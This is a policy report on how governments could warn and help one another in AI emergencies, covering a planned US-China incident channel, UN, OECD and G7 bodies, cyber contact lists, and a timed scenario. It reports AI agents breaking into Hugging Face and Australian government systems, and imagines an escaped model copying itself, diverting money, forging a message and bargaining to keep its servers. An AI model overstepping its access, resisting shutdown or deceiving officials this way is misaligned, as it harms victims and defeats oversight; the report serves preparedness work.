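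| Financial crisis | Minutes to months | Partly, from market prices | Mostly private firms that depend on central banks | Low | Often, because loans and guarantees can calm a panic |
| Cyberattack | Minutes to months | Sometimes | Mostly private firms | High | Sometimes, with a fix or by taking over the attacker's servers |
| AI emergency | Minutes to months | Often only the developer or the victim | Mostly private firms | High | Usually for a closed model, but not for an open-weight or stolen one |

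The health deadlines would be much too slow for some AI emergencies. OpenAI's agents needed less than 13 hours in July to gain extensive control of Hugging Face's servers, and a government following the 72-hour timetable could still have been assessing the event two days later. Financial regulators can at least use the hours when markets are closed, as the Swiss authorities did when they had a weekend to deal with Credit Suisse. At Hugging Face, the weekend helped the intruder. But an AI-assisted epidemic would spread at the speed of a disease, so the health timetable might suit it fairly well.

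AI emergencies differ from nuclear accidents most in being harder for outsiders to detect. Ruthenium-106 is normally absent from the air, so laboratories across Europe could recognise amounts far too small to hurt anyone. An AI agent's traffic looks much like other traffic. Australia learned of the intrusion at Services Australia only because OpenAI had searched its own records. If AI causes a blackout, people may not realise that AI was behind it or that the same system is still running elsewhere. Without an equivalent of the laboratories' air filters, an inquiry would have much less evidence to present to a government that denied everything.

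Private ownership is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. Banks are private too, but regulators have strong leverage over them because banks need licences and, in a panic, a central bank's money. A government has similar leverage over a developer based on its territory. Other governments are closer to Iceland's position in 2008, when only one institution could supply what the country needed and it was free to refuse, as Washington refused Britain in June. The WannaCry attack is a more hopeful precedent. Microsoft quickly released a fix, even for versions of Windows it no longer normally supported. No treaty required this, though helping its customers was also in the company's interest.

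AI's military value creates a harder problem. The early notification convention covers any nuclear reactor, wherever it is, but its list of facilities and activities omits nuclear weapons, though countries may report weapons accidents voluntarily. This division is workable because power reactors and warheads are separate objects, but the same AI model can write office software and search for flaws in an enemy's networks. A treaty that excluded military AI might therefore exclude the most capable models altogether.

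Keeping a software flaw secret can leave its users open to attack. WannaCry spread with the help of a tool that the NSA had built to exploit a flaw in Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked the tool a month before the attack. While the flaw stayed secret, the NSA could use it for spying, but Microsoft could not repair it. Governments face much the same choice between secrecy and disclosure over the cryptographic weaknesses that AI models found in 2026.

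None of the older systems handles well a hazard that people can copy without limit and nobody can recall. Ruthenium-106 has a half-life of about a year, an epidemic can run out of people to infect, and a loan can end a bank run by convincing depositors that the money is there. A stolen AI model does not weaken with time, although better defences may make it less dangerous. Malicious software is the closest match, since security teams rarely eliminate it and mostly protect the computers it attacks.

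### What carries over

The arrangements that depend on people and law transfer most easily to AI. Round-the-clock contact points are cheap and would work for any hazard. A duty to pass on an assumed cause without waiting for proof would also work for any hazard, and it matters even more for AI because proof may take so long. The terms of the assistance convention are also useful. If Poland invited engineers from a Californian developer to examine a hospital's network, both sides would want to know who was in charge, who would pay, who could sue and what the engineers were allowed to disclose. Settling these questions beforehand could save days. The confidentiality clause might need to be stronger, since the engineers could see Polish patients' records and the Poles could learn how an American model works.

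A short list of events that countries must always report would also work for AI, provided that it names events people can recognise early, such as the theft of a model's weights. The health regulations' four questions are a good supplement for events that nobody foresaw. An official can answer them within hours using rough judgements, and the country does not need to agree with its neighbours about the cause first.

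A shared scale of severity would be harder to copy. Mengesha points out that the IAEA's standard classifications let countries interpret an incident without negotiating terms during it, but that AI harms often lack such clear boundaries. Even on the nuclear scale, early ratings understated the severity of the 2011 Fukushima accident. Japan first rated it 4 out of 7, then 5, and finally 7 a month after it began. A provisional rating is still more useful than none if everyone expects it to change.

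WHO's power to act on unofficial reports would only partly work for AI. It would let an international body question a government that had kept quiet, but only if someone outside that government had evidence. That evidence would have to come from victims, cloud companies, security researchers or employees, and any of them might have only a fragment of it.

Familiarity takes the longest to acquire. Central banks could restore their swap lines in four days because they had used them before, and IAEA staff stay in practice by handling false alarms. Mengesha argues that AI governance cannot develop this way, because the older systems built trust over decades and a severe AI emergency may leave no time to learn from mistakes. This is probably too pessimistic about minor incidents, and there were many in 2026. Governments could use them as practice at little risk, but only if they hear about them.

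The older systems would handle much of the response to many AI emergencies. The health regulations apply to a dangerous outbreak whatever its origin, so a pathogen designed with AI would trigger the same duties as a natural one. The IAEA's centre would respond to a reactor accident whether a person or an AI agent had caused it, and central banks would lend dollars in a panic that trading programs had started. But a model that had escaped to rented computers in three countries and had not yet hurt anyone would fit none of their triggers well. The cyber rules might cover the original break-in or theft, but no agency in any of the four systems is responsible for finding the model's copies.

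## What can states already use to warn and help each other?

If a model escaped onto rented computers in several countries, the governments involved would first need to contact one another. The most important new arrangement is a planned communication line between the United States and China, which together have about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Governments already have several UN, OECD and G7 bodies, which mostly study or discuss AI, and some older contact lists for cyberattacks.

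### What Washington and Beijing agreed

President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and each government published an account of the results. The passages on AI are short and nearly identical. In the Chinese version, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the countries agree to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". In the American version, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the channel is for "SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", a term President Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake.

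Both statements also announce a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of the technology. The Chinese text puts the next exchange in November, while the American one says "by November".

The plan grew out of trade talks. In May, the presidents agreed in Beijing that their governments should discuss AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first session took place in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on the incident channel in those meetings, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

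According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The channel would let the two sides alert each other directly to serious incidents. Bessent also expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, but he warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

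### What the Shenzhen meeting added

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Jornal do Comércio's *Xi pede cooperação dos EUA para manter IA sob controle humano* (2026) reported that they were due to discuss the details of the channel that day, but they announced none. According to Global Times (2026), Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The Global Times account of the meeting does not mention the channel.

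Trump had rejected global regulation of AI, according to the Brazilian paper's headline. Back in Washington on 20 November, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no information on what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The word usually refers to preventive measures, such as limits on what a model may do, which could make emergencies rarer but would not help anyone respond to one.

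Bessent described a more specific result to CNBC the same day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans must take part in any military decision made by AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported this, citing Reuters, in *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*. The agreement seems to go further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. It could make AI less likely to cause a clash between the two militaries. However, Bessent's account is one side's spoken summary, and "take part" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a whole operation in advance.

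In the same interview, Bessent said America's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was to stay ahead of them. So officials who will have to believe each other's warnings are also telling the public that the other side's technology is a threat.

### Is the channel working?

The public evidence suggests that the channel is still only a plan. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, in mid-November, there was no public information on who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either government should do after an alert. UDN then reported, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, that the two sides had confirmed the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. On 24 November, a Caixin commentary by Gilad Abiri (2026) also described that round as still to come. It is unclear whether the talks took place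 on the 27th or whether the channel has opened since.

The governments might have set up a line without announcing it. Offices that already know about it could call each other, but a developer, cloud company or hospital with crucial evidence would not know which office to send it to.

#### Who would answer?

Kahn (2026), in *Beijing and Washington agree to talk about an AI hotline*, raised this question before the summit, and neither government has answered it in public. Bessent and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who leads the trade negotiations, are in charge of the dialogue. Both can reach their presidents quickly, but neither runs the agencies that would investigate an intrusion or examine a model. If a message reached the US Treasury overnight, someone there would have to know whether to alert CISA, the FBI, the Commerce Department or the new Super Intelligence Force. Trump had also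 just replaced the White House's cyber director, another obvious contact, after a series of technology outages.

Because the channel is tied to trade talks, officials from the two sides will meet regularly, but a trade dispute could interrupt their contact. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. The presidents still met three days later, so the arrangement has survived one dispute of this kind. A larger dispute, for instance over Taiwan, would be more likely to disrupt it.

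#### What counts as an incident?

Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, told AFP that possible incidents include a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI, or a market crash, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The agreed wording could include all of these or almost none. Bessent has described the US-China channel as a way for each government to notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes. That covers some emergencies much better than others, and a government might have reasons to stay silent in each of them.

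| Event | Does Bessent's description cover it? | Why a government might stay silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An American company's test agent breaks into a Chinese hospital network | Yes, once the company has told its government | The intrusion might look like spying |
| A thief steals the weights of an American model | Probably, though nobody may be hurt yet | Chinese intelligence might go looking for a copy |
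| Criminals attack American banks with a Chinese open-weight model | Unclear, since the Chinese government may know nothing about it | An admission might encourage a ban on Chinese models |
| Trading agents built by several companies set off a market crash | Unclear, since no single model may be responsible | Confirmation might deepen the panic |

Warnings are most awkward when a model has been stolen. The United States would want Chinese cloud companies to look out for a stolen American model, but a warning would also tell a rival government that one of America's most advanced models was for sale. Officials might reasonably wait until they had searched elsewhere, and by then copies might have spread.

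A channel limited to each side's own models would also miss warnings from victims, who may notice an incident first, as Hugging Face did in July. For example, Chinese officials who found an unknown agent in a power company's network would want to ask whether it was American. The governments could easily agree to allow such questions as well as notifications, but they have not announced such an agreement.

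### An accident that might look like an attack

The best case for the channel is that it could stop one government from mistaking another's accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche made this argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November, writing that if AI agents like those in the OpenAI cases got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The Straits Times reports that LaRoche called a hotline "a step in the right direction".

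American and Chinese security experts who hold unofficial talks warned in September that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or start a military cyber operation. One government might then have only minutes to decide whether the other was attacking it, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The experts proposed putting nuclear systems off limits to AI, requiring human control of serious cyberattacks, and setting up a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*.

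LaRoche gives the example of crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. The two governments set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, by mistake. The United States sent carrier aircraft to the scene, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders who saw American warplanes heading towards the war could have assumed they had a much more hostile purpose.

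Johnson knew what had happened and where his aircraft were going, but an American president might not know what an AI agent had done or where it was going next. OpenAI took 54 days to notice that its agent had broken into an Australian government portal. If the portal had been Chinese, a hotline could not have carried a warning during those 54 days, because nobody in Washington would have known about the break-in.

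#### Why an early warning is more convincing

Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent in an electricity network and think an accident and an attack are equally likely. They ask the US government, which says it was an accident. If the US government would say so after 99 per cent of accidents and 90 per cent of attacks, the answer should raise their estimate of the chance of an accident only from 50 to 52 per cent.

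A warning that arrives before the victim notices anything is much better evidence of an accident, because attackers rarely reveal their attacks. If Washington would manage to send such a warning after 60 per cent of accidents, and would send one as a trick in only 5 per cent of attacks, the estimated probability of an accident should rise to about 92 per cent.

A channel also has a drawback, because once officials expect early warnings, silence looks suspicious. Using the same illustrative percentages, the absence of a warning should lower the Chinese estimate of the chance of an accident from 50 to about 30 per cent, yet the silence might mean only that an American company had not checked its logs. A government that opens a channel therefore needs its companies to report quickly, or the channel could make some misunderstandings worse.

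#### Warnings that help even a distrustful government

Some information sent through the channel is useful even if the other side does not believe the explanation that comes with it. An American message might list the internet addresses the agent was using, the passwords it had stolen and the time it first got in. Chinese engineers could check these against their own records and block the agent within the hour, even if their superiors still suspected the CIA. Hugging Face and OpenAI matched their evidence in much this way in July. The message would also reveal something about how Americans trace intrusions, so intelligence agencies might resist sending it.

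Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, expects cooperation to begin with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. Such exchanges may be enough for many accidents, but probably not for a model that is still spreading, because China might need to know how the model works to stop it.

Sending a message does not contain an incident either, and the agreement obliges neither country to take containment measures for the other. LaRoche argues that the two governments also have no shared criteria for deciding when an incident deserves a warning, and no common understanding of how to respond to one.

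### Earlier lines between the two countries

The United States and China set up a direct line between their capitals in 1998 and added a military one in 2008, according to a 2024 Lawfare article. The article argues for an AI hotline and suggests that it could build on these lines. The presidents could therefore already speak to each other about an AI emergency. A dedicated channel would be worth having mainly if it let technical staff talk sooner, about incidents too small or too uncertain to take to a president.

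A hotline helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, but China refused. States can refuse calls to show displeasure, and they are most tempted to do so in a crisis.

Communication lines can also fall into disuse. In September 2015, Presidents Xi and Obama agreed on a hotline for cybercrime requests and regular talks between ministers. That agreement also came out of a Washington summit, and its text was more detailed than the 2026 one, but the talks lapsed after 2017. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write in the title of their article, *Before the first AI crisis*, that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking", and the cybercrime hotline is a good reason to agree. If officials never use a line for minor matters, they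 may not know the person at the other end when a serious one arises.

The armed forces seem closer to such a habit. Their working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting on 2 and 3 November, and naval officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss safety at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw these working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability outlast the two leaders' personal relations. If an AI system disrupted military networks, the military line might well be the better one to use. Officials would need to know which line to choose, since conflicting accounts of the same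 incident from two offices could do more harm than no account at all.

A hotline between two countries leaves out any other country involved in an emergency. In a scenario described in Lawfare, China learns that a very capable civilian AI in a third country has begun accumulating money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. China could call Washington, but the call would not include the third country, which could switch the system off.

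### The United Nations

Three days after the Washington summit, China's foreign ministry repeated that China considers the UN the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Almost every country belongs to the UN, so it could reach the third country in Lawfare's example. But the UN's two new AI bodies were not set up to warn states of emergencies or help them respond.

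The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. Neither covers military AI. The panel's 40 experts work part-time and summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits in a yearly report. If a model escaped in September, the panel might not publish a useful account of it until the following summer. Developers have no duty to give the panel access to their models. The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting for governments, companies and others, with the first two planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

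The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, first suggested an "emergency platform" in 2021 and set it out in detail in 2023. It would be a set of procedures rather than a permanent organisation. When a shock was large enough to affect much of the world, the secretary-general would bring together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and others to agree on what each would do. The possible shocks included major disruption in cyberspace, dangerous biological events and crises that nobody had foreseen, so an AI emergency could qualify.

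Member states have been wary of giving the secretary-general this role. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, they asked him to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response to global shocks within its existing authority, but they did not create the platform. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so the platform's future depends partly on whether his successor wants it.

The platform would suit the later stages of an emergency better than the first hours. If an AI-driven attack stopped ports and payments in forty countries, UN agencies could help get food and medicine moving again, which is work they already do. But they could not tell a cloud company which customer's machines were running a stray model. By the time a shock was large enough to activate the platform, the chance to contain it most easily would probably have passed.

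Unlike other UN bodies, the Security Council can pass resolutions that bind every member, and it can meet within hours. It has stretched its mandate before, as when it declared the Ebola epidemic a threat to peace in 2014. In principle, it could order every country to shut down a particular AI system. But the United States and China can each veto such an order, and the developer would probably be based in one of them. The Council also has no engineers to advise it. It would be most useful when the United States and China already agreed on what to do and needed other countries to go along.

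### The network of AI institutes

The people best able to explain a dangerous model to a foreign government mostly work for developers or for national AI institutes. Ten members founded an international network of these institutes in 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not a founding member. At the end of 2025 the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have tested models together and compared their methods.

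Some national AI institutes have better access to frontier models than any international body. The British and American institutes test models before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. In an emergency, a British specialist who had spent weeks testing a model might be able to tell an Australian minister within an hour whether it could plausibly take over a power company's network.

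But the network has no mandate to respond to emergencies, no duty roster of its own and no power to give orders. Its members' agreements with developers may also forbid them to share what they know. This confidentiality is sensible in normal times, because developers would otherwise show the institutes less, but in an emergency a specialist might have to ask a company's lawyers for permission before answering a foreign colleague. An institute that has tested only the released version of a model may also know little about a research version that has escaped.

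The network's weaknesses seem easier to repair than the UN's. Its members could exchange telephone numbers, agree who is on duty and settle the confidentiality question without a treaty. But China is not in the network, so members would still have to rely on the bilateral channel for models developed there.

### The OECD and the G7

The OECD mostly records AI incidents and helps governments describe them in the same way. It has defined what counts as an AI incident, runs a public monitor that collects cases from news reports, and published a common reporting framework in February 2025. The framework could save time in an emergency because officials in different countries would know what each other meant by "severe". But the monitor is no use for early warning, because it collects incidents only after journalists have reported them. The OECD also has no investigators and cannot require a company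 to answer its questions.

Since 2023, the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has asked AI developers to follow a voluntary code of conduct that encourages them to share information about incidents. The OECD collects and publishes companies' descriptions of how they manage risks, but these cover general practice and do not serve as alerts.

In an emergency, the G7 would be more valuable as a group of leaders and ministers who know one another and can hold a call at short notice. When Japan's currency rose sharply after the earthquake of March 2011, the G7's finance ministers agreed by telephone within a week of the disaster to intervene together. They could act because each controlled money or a central bank that could move it. In an AI emergency, the American president would have powers over most of the leading developers, and the other leaders could protect their own countries' networks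 and search their own data centres. But somebody would have to tell the leaders what was happening, and the G7 has no permanent staff to do so.

| Body | Mandate for AI emergencies | Staff on call | Technical access to models | Authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN scientific panel | None, since it reports on evidence | No | None of its own | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | None, since it is a yearly discussion | No | None | None |
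| Proposed UN emergency platform | Would cover many kinds of global shock | Would borrow staff from UN agencies | None planned | Could convene but not command |
| Institutes' network | None, since it works on testing | Not as a network | Good in some countries, by agreement with developers | None |
| OECD | None, since it works on definitions and data | No | None | None |
| G7 | No standing one, but leaders may discuss any crisis | Only national officials | Through its members, mainly the United States | Only its members' own powers |

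### Telephone lists for cyberattacks

Governments also have older contact networks that were not set up for AI but could carry some AI warnings. About 80 countries have joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which requires each to keep a contact point open at all hours for urgent help with investigations. The G7 runs a similar network that many non-members have joined. Police use both networks to ask a foreign counterpart to preserve computer records before a company deletes them. Since 2024 the UN has also kept a directory of officials governments can contact about serious cyber incidents, and more than 100 countries have named someone.

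These lists might have saved the five days that OpenAI's message took to get from a public mailbox to Australia's cyber specialists. If the company had told the US government instead, American officials could have used the lists to find an Australian contact the same day.

These channels would work less well for an escaped model that had not yet broken any law or damaged any network. A police officer on night duty in Singapore may know how to preserve a server's records but not why a foreign model renting computers with its own money is urgent. The contact point may also have no power to order a customer's machines switched off, which is a much bigger request than preserving evidence. China is not a party to the Budapest Convention.

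### The September initiative

A few days before the Washington summit, world leaders proposed establishing control over AI, but the United States and China did not join them. UNN's *China and the US will open an "AI communication channel"* (2026) mentions the proposal only in a linked headline of 22 September, so it gives very little basis for judging the proposal.

Without the two countries, rules on how developers control their models would miss most of the leading developers. An agreement to warn one another and help with repairs could still be worthwhile, because the supporters would be protecting their own hospitals and power stations. The two governments stayed out of the broad initiative but announced their own channel within days, so they have not refused all cooperation. They may prefer an arrangement in which nobody else has a say. Chan told AFP that a grand bargain or an arms control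 treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

### Is any existing body suited to a global AI crisis?

Chatham House judges that none of the international bodies it names, including the UN, the OECD, the EU and the G20, yet appears well suited to dealing with a global AI crisis. It argues that international bodies lack the power to enforce rules on states and companies, and that the UN lacks the speed and technical skill to keep up with the technology. Spending cuts are making this worse. The UN also tends to decide by consensus, which weakens what it agrees, and the United States has withdrawn from several international organisations, including WHO.

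The judgement seems right, but some of these reasons apply more to regulation than to emergencies. The IAEA's emergency centre cannot force a country to do anything, yet it can pass a warning to the rest of the world within seconds. The need for consensus is a serious obstacle when 193 countries are negotiating a treaty, but much less of one if they have agreed beforehand that a duty officer may forward a message. The more basic problem is that no existing body has the job of receiving an AI warning at night, and none employs people who could tell whether it was serious.

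Chatham House also says that US–Chinese rivalry has stalled talks on global AI governance. That assessment now looks slightly too pessimistic, because the two governments have since held a dialogue and promised a channel. But they have not built much yet, and other countries have no part in it.

Existing health and financial systems could manage some of the harm from a global AI crisis, but the gap is widest when responders must deal with the AI system itself. If a model escaped from a Californian company and was running on rented computers in Ireland, Singapore and China, the US government could question the developer and ask American cloud companies to search their records. It could reach Ireland and Singapore through the cyber contact lists, and the institutes might help explain what to look for. It could also try the new channel to China, though that might not be staffed. Each of these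 calls would be separate, so Ireland and China might receive different accounts.

Someone would then have to establish the facts in a way that governments that distrust one another would accept. Chatham House considers this increasingly hard because countries rely on different sources of information and cannot agree on what counts as credible evidence. After the radioactive release of 2017, laboratories in many countries could compare air samples. Only a few institutes could do comparable work on a dangerous AI model, and they would need the developer or a cloud company to give them material to examine.

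## What would a timely collective response require?

Suppose the escaped Californian model from the earlier example, with copies on rented computers in Ireland, Singapore and China, starts disrupting payments in Ghana. Many Ghanaians pay for food and transport by mobile phone. The model has been diverting small sums to rent more servers, and its attempts to hide the transfers are jamming the payment system. Ghana has no frontier developer and was not a founding member of the network of AI institutes.

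In this invented case, the trouble begins at 6 a.m. on a Saturday in Accra and Dublin, when it is 2 p.m. in Singapore and Beijing and 10 p.m. on Friday in California. The timings are based on the assumption that governments have prepared well.

### 6 a.m.: payments fail

The duty manager at a mobile payment company sees transfers failing and has to decide whether to disconnect the company from the banks. Disconnecting would limit the damage, but shops would have to turn customers away. The manager needs standing permission from the central bank to disconnect for an hour, and the phone number of someone at the national cyber agency who can be reached at weekends. Both are domestic arrangements, but no international response can start until the manager has called the agency.

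### 7 a.m.: Ghana suspects AI

The agency's specialists notice that the intruder changes tactics within seconds of each attempt to block it, which suggests that AI is involved. Its commands come from rented servers in Dublin and Singapore. The duty officer has to decide whether to warn other governments before anyone can prove it is AI.

Governments need shared triggers for a collective response that apply even when AI's role is only suspected. The legal scholar Truby, in *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, proposes a common set of triggers with criteria for cases in which AI's role is only credibly suspected. Gomez and colleagues' criteria could also work, since they allow for different levels of confidence about AI's role. Chatham House suggests agreeing on "red lines" that would activate particular procedures when crossed. A red line against uncontrolled self-copying would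 cover this case, but nobody in Accra knows yet that the model has copied itself, so victims also need a trigger based on what they can see.

The developer needs one too. In September 2024, computer scientists including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao met governance experts in Venice, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). They met as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western researchers. Their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (IDAIS, 2024) recommends that national AI safety authorities agree on incident reporting, contingency plans and "tripwires". A tripwire at the Californian company might have raised the alarm on Friday, when the model first got out.

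The Ghanaian officer may be wrong, so the first request should be small. Ghana could send Ireland and Singapore a list of the suspicious internet addresses and ask them to find out who is renting the machines and to keep the records. If the cause turned out to be a faulty update, a few foreign officials would have lost an hour.

### 8 a.m.: two messages reach Dublin

Each country needs someone available at any hour to read a warning. Truby wants every country to name a 24-hour contact point for AI emergencies. The World Internet Conference suggests specialist contacts, with agreed criteria for escalation and deadlines for replies. Keeping one person on duty at all times means covering 168 hours a week, which takes at least five staff once holidays and illness are included. A poorer country might share a contact point with its neighbours or give the job to its existing cyber team.

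Suppose that ten minutes after Ghana's warning, the Irish officer receives a second message that cancels it, written by the AI model in the same style. The officer has to decide which message to believe, and a phone call may not help because AI can imitate voices. The two offices need to have already exchanged digital keys for signing messages, or a list of code words on paper. The paper list is a sensible backup now that AI models have found weaknesses in cryptography.

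Truby recommends authenticated, analogue methods such as radio. Radio would help if the internet failed, but the officers would still need the code words, because anyone with a transmitter could claim to speak for Ghana. The Institute for Security and Technology has a project, CATALINK, to build a resilient communication system for preventing conflict. A similar system could also carry AI warnings.

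Authentication proves who sent a message but not whether it is true. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) describes how some of OpenAI's agents began signing their messages to one another during the Hugging Face incident. The agents still organised their work around a mistaken belief about how OpenAI would judge it. Simon, who works at Microsoft Security and has studied communication in disasters, suggests that a false claim might even spread further if people trust its sender. Warnings should therefore separate what the sender observed from what the sender inferred.

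### 9 a.m.: somebody has to take charge

The Irish cloud company finds that its customer's machines are exchanging data with machines in China. Four governments are now involved, and the United States will be the fifth once someone identifies the developer. If each government kept in touch with all the others, five governments would need ten conversations and 30 would need 435. A coordinator who spoke to each government would reduce those numbers to five and 30.

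The governments should have chosen that coordinator months earlier, because discussing it now would waste the morning. The coordinator would keep one record of what everyone knows, bring the right people onto a call and propose when to act. Truby wants a global coordinator with support from technical experts, police and disaster specialists.

Suppose the model then writes to Ghana's central bank and offers to restore payments if the authorities leave its servers alone. Criminals who lock hospital files already negotiate with their victims in a similar way. According to the NUS Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, Truby's second article on the subject considers who could legitimately speak for humanity to an escaped superintelligence, and proposes a single authorised channel for communication and containment. A single channel would also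 be useful with a much less capable system, because five governments might otherwise send contradictory replies.

### 10 a.m.: finding out what it is

The Future Society promotes tools that might help to trace the intruder, including cryptographic identification for AI agents. An agent with this identification would be easy to trace unless it had removed it. In this case, specialists at a national AI institute recognise the intruder's way of working from earlier tests. In a register of models, which IDAIS recommends, they find the emergency number for the company in California, where it is 2 a.m.

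When foreign officials contact an AI company, the engineer who answers has to decide what to tell them. The officials want to know how much memory a copy of the AI needs, how the copies communicate, and whether the others will react if one disappears. To get answers quickly, the officials need a technical team that the company already knows and confidentiality terms that everyone has already signed.

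Chatham House proposes rapid-response teams of this kind, starting with allies that already share intelligence, and sees the institutes' network as the best place for them. The Future Society points out that developers might withdraw the institutes' access to their models if the institutes became enforcers. The teams should therefore give advice and leave orders to regulators.

An allied team would not include China, which has some of the copies. The company and the US government may not want Chinese engineers to learn how the model works. The company could send them a digital fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The engineers could then search for files with the same code without learning anything useful about the model. But changing a single number in the file produces a completely different code, so the search would miss a copy that had altered itself. To find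 that copy, the engineers would need to know how the model behaves, which is more sensitive. Governments can agree beforehand which details a company may release in an emergency, but they will still have to give up some secrecy to find every copy.

### Noon: disconnecting the copies

The coordinator wants all three countries to disconnect the copies in the same minute, because a copy that detects the others disappearing may move elsewhere. Officials in Dublin, Singapore and Beijing each have to decide whether to order this. They need laws that let them act on an urgent foreign request by ordering a cloud company to save a machine's contents and disconnect it for a limited time.

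In its account of the Athens Roundtable dialogue in London, The Future Society recommends emergency powers with explicit thresholds and clear leadership. Chatham House would go further by making such powers available automatically when a trigger condition occurs, subject to judicial limits and transparency. The powers would include rapid requests for data and temporary restrictions on AI systems. This seems reasonable if an official still decides whether to use the powers, so that a mistaken alert in one country does not automatically shut down a server in another.

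Some governments will object that foreigners should not decide what runs on their territory. A request they can refuse would meet most of that objection, provided they have to answer by a deadline. Without an answer, other governments would not know whether to wait. If Beijing refuses at 11.30, for example, Ireland and Singapore can go ahead at noon while Ghana blocks the Chinese machines' addresses.

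It would also help to know in advance how everyone is likely to act. Mengesha proposes a "Scenario Response Registry", run by a public authority. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for particular scenarios, covering what they would do, what would make them act and what resources they would commit. Comparing the plans might show that the Irish cloud company can disconnect a customer within 20 minutes but the Singaporean one waits for a court order. Companies with good plans could get lighter regulation or access to government contracts. A company might also post a bond and lose it if it failed to act as promised.

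Such a registry would be useful to an attacker, or to a model looking for the cloud company slowest to respond. Mengesha would allow wide access to the scenarios but restrict the plans to the organisations concerned and the authority. This reduces the danger, but the authority would still need to keep the plans away from AI systems that might one day be involved in one of the scenarios.

Six hours have passed since payments failed. The information has gone through seven handovers, from the payment company to Ghana's cyber agency, then to foreign contact points, the coordinator, the technical team, the developer, the national authorities and finally the cloud companies. If each handover had taken four hours, because nobody answered or a lawyer had to check something, the copies would have stayed online for 28 hours. Doubling every six hours, they would have multiplied about 25-fold instead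 of twofold.

### 6 p.m.: repairs, and a flaw that others share

The copies are offline, but Ghana's payment records are full of errors. The government has to decide whether to let foreign engineers see its citizens' transactions. It needs terms of assistance that cover privacy, costs and legal claims, much like those in the nuclear assistance convention. It also needs engineers who are available to help. Tran mentions the EU's Civil Protection Mechanism, through which member states share resources in disasters, as a precedent for rapid help. The Future Society wants international institutions to fund the development of national and regional capacity, and the World Internet Conference recommends cheap public tools in local languages and long-term technical support. These measures would help more if provided before the emergency, since engineers new to Ghana's payment system may spend their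 first day learning how it works.

The model got in through a flaw in payment software that banks in 20 other countries also use. The software's maker and the coordinator have to decide whom to tell before a fix exists. Suppose each government that learns the details has a 2 per cent chance of leaking them within a week, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that week is about 10 per cent if five governments know and about 45 per cent if 30 do.

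The details should therefore go to very few people. The other countries could receive an instruction to turn off a particular feature, without an explanation of how to exploit the flaw. A skilled attacker might still work out the flaw from the instruction, so the maker would have to fix it quickly. The governments need to agree on this order of disclosure beforehand, because a country that learns later that others knew first may not share its own discoveries next time.

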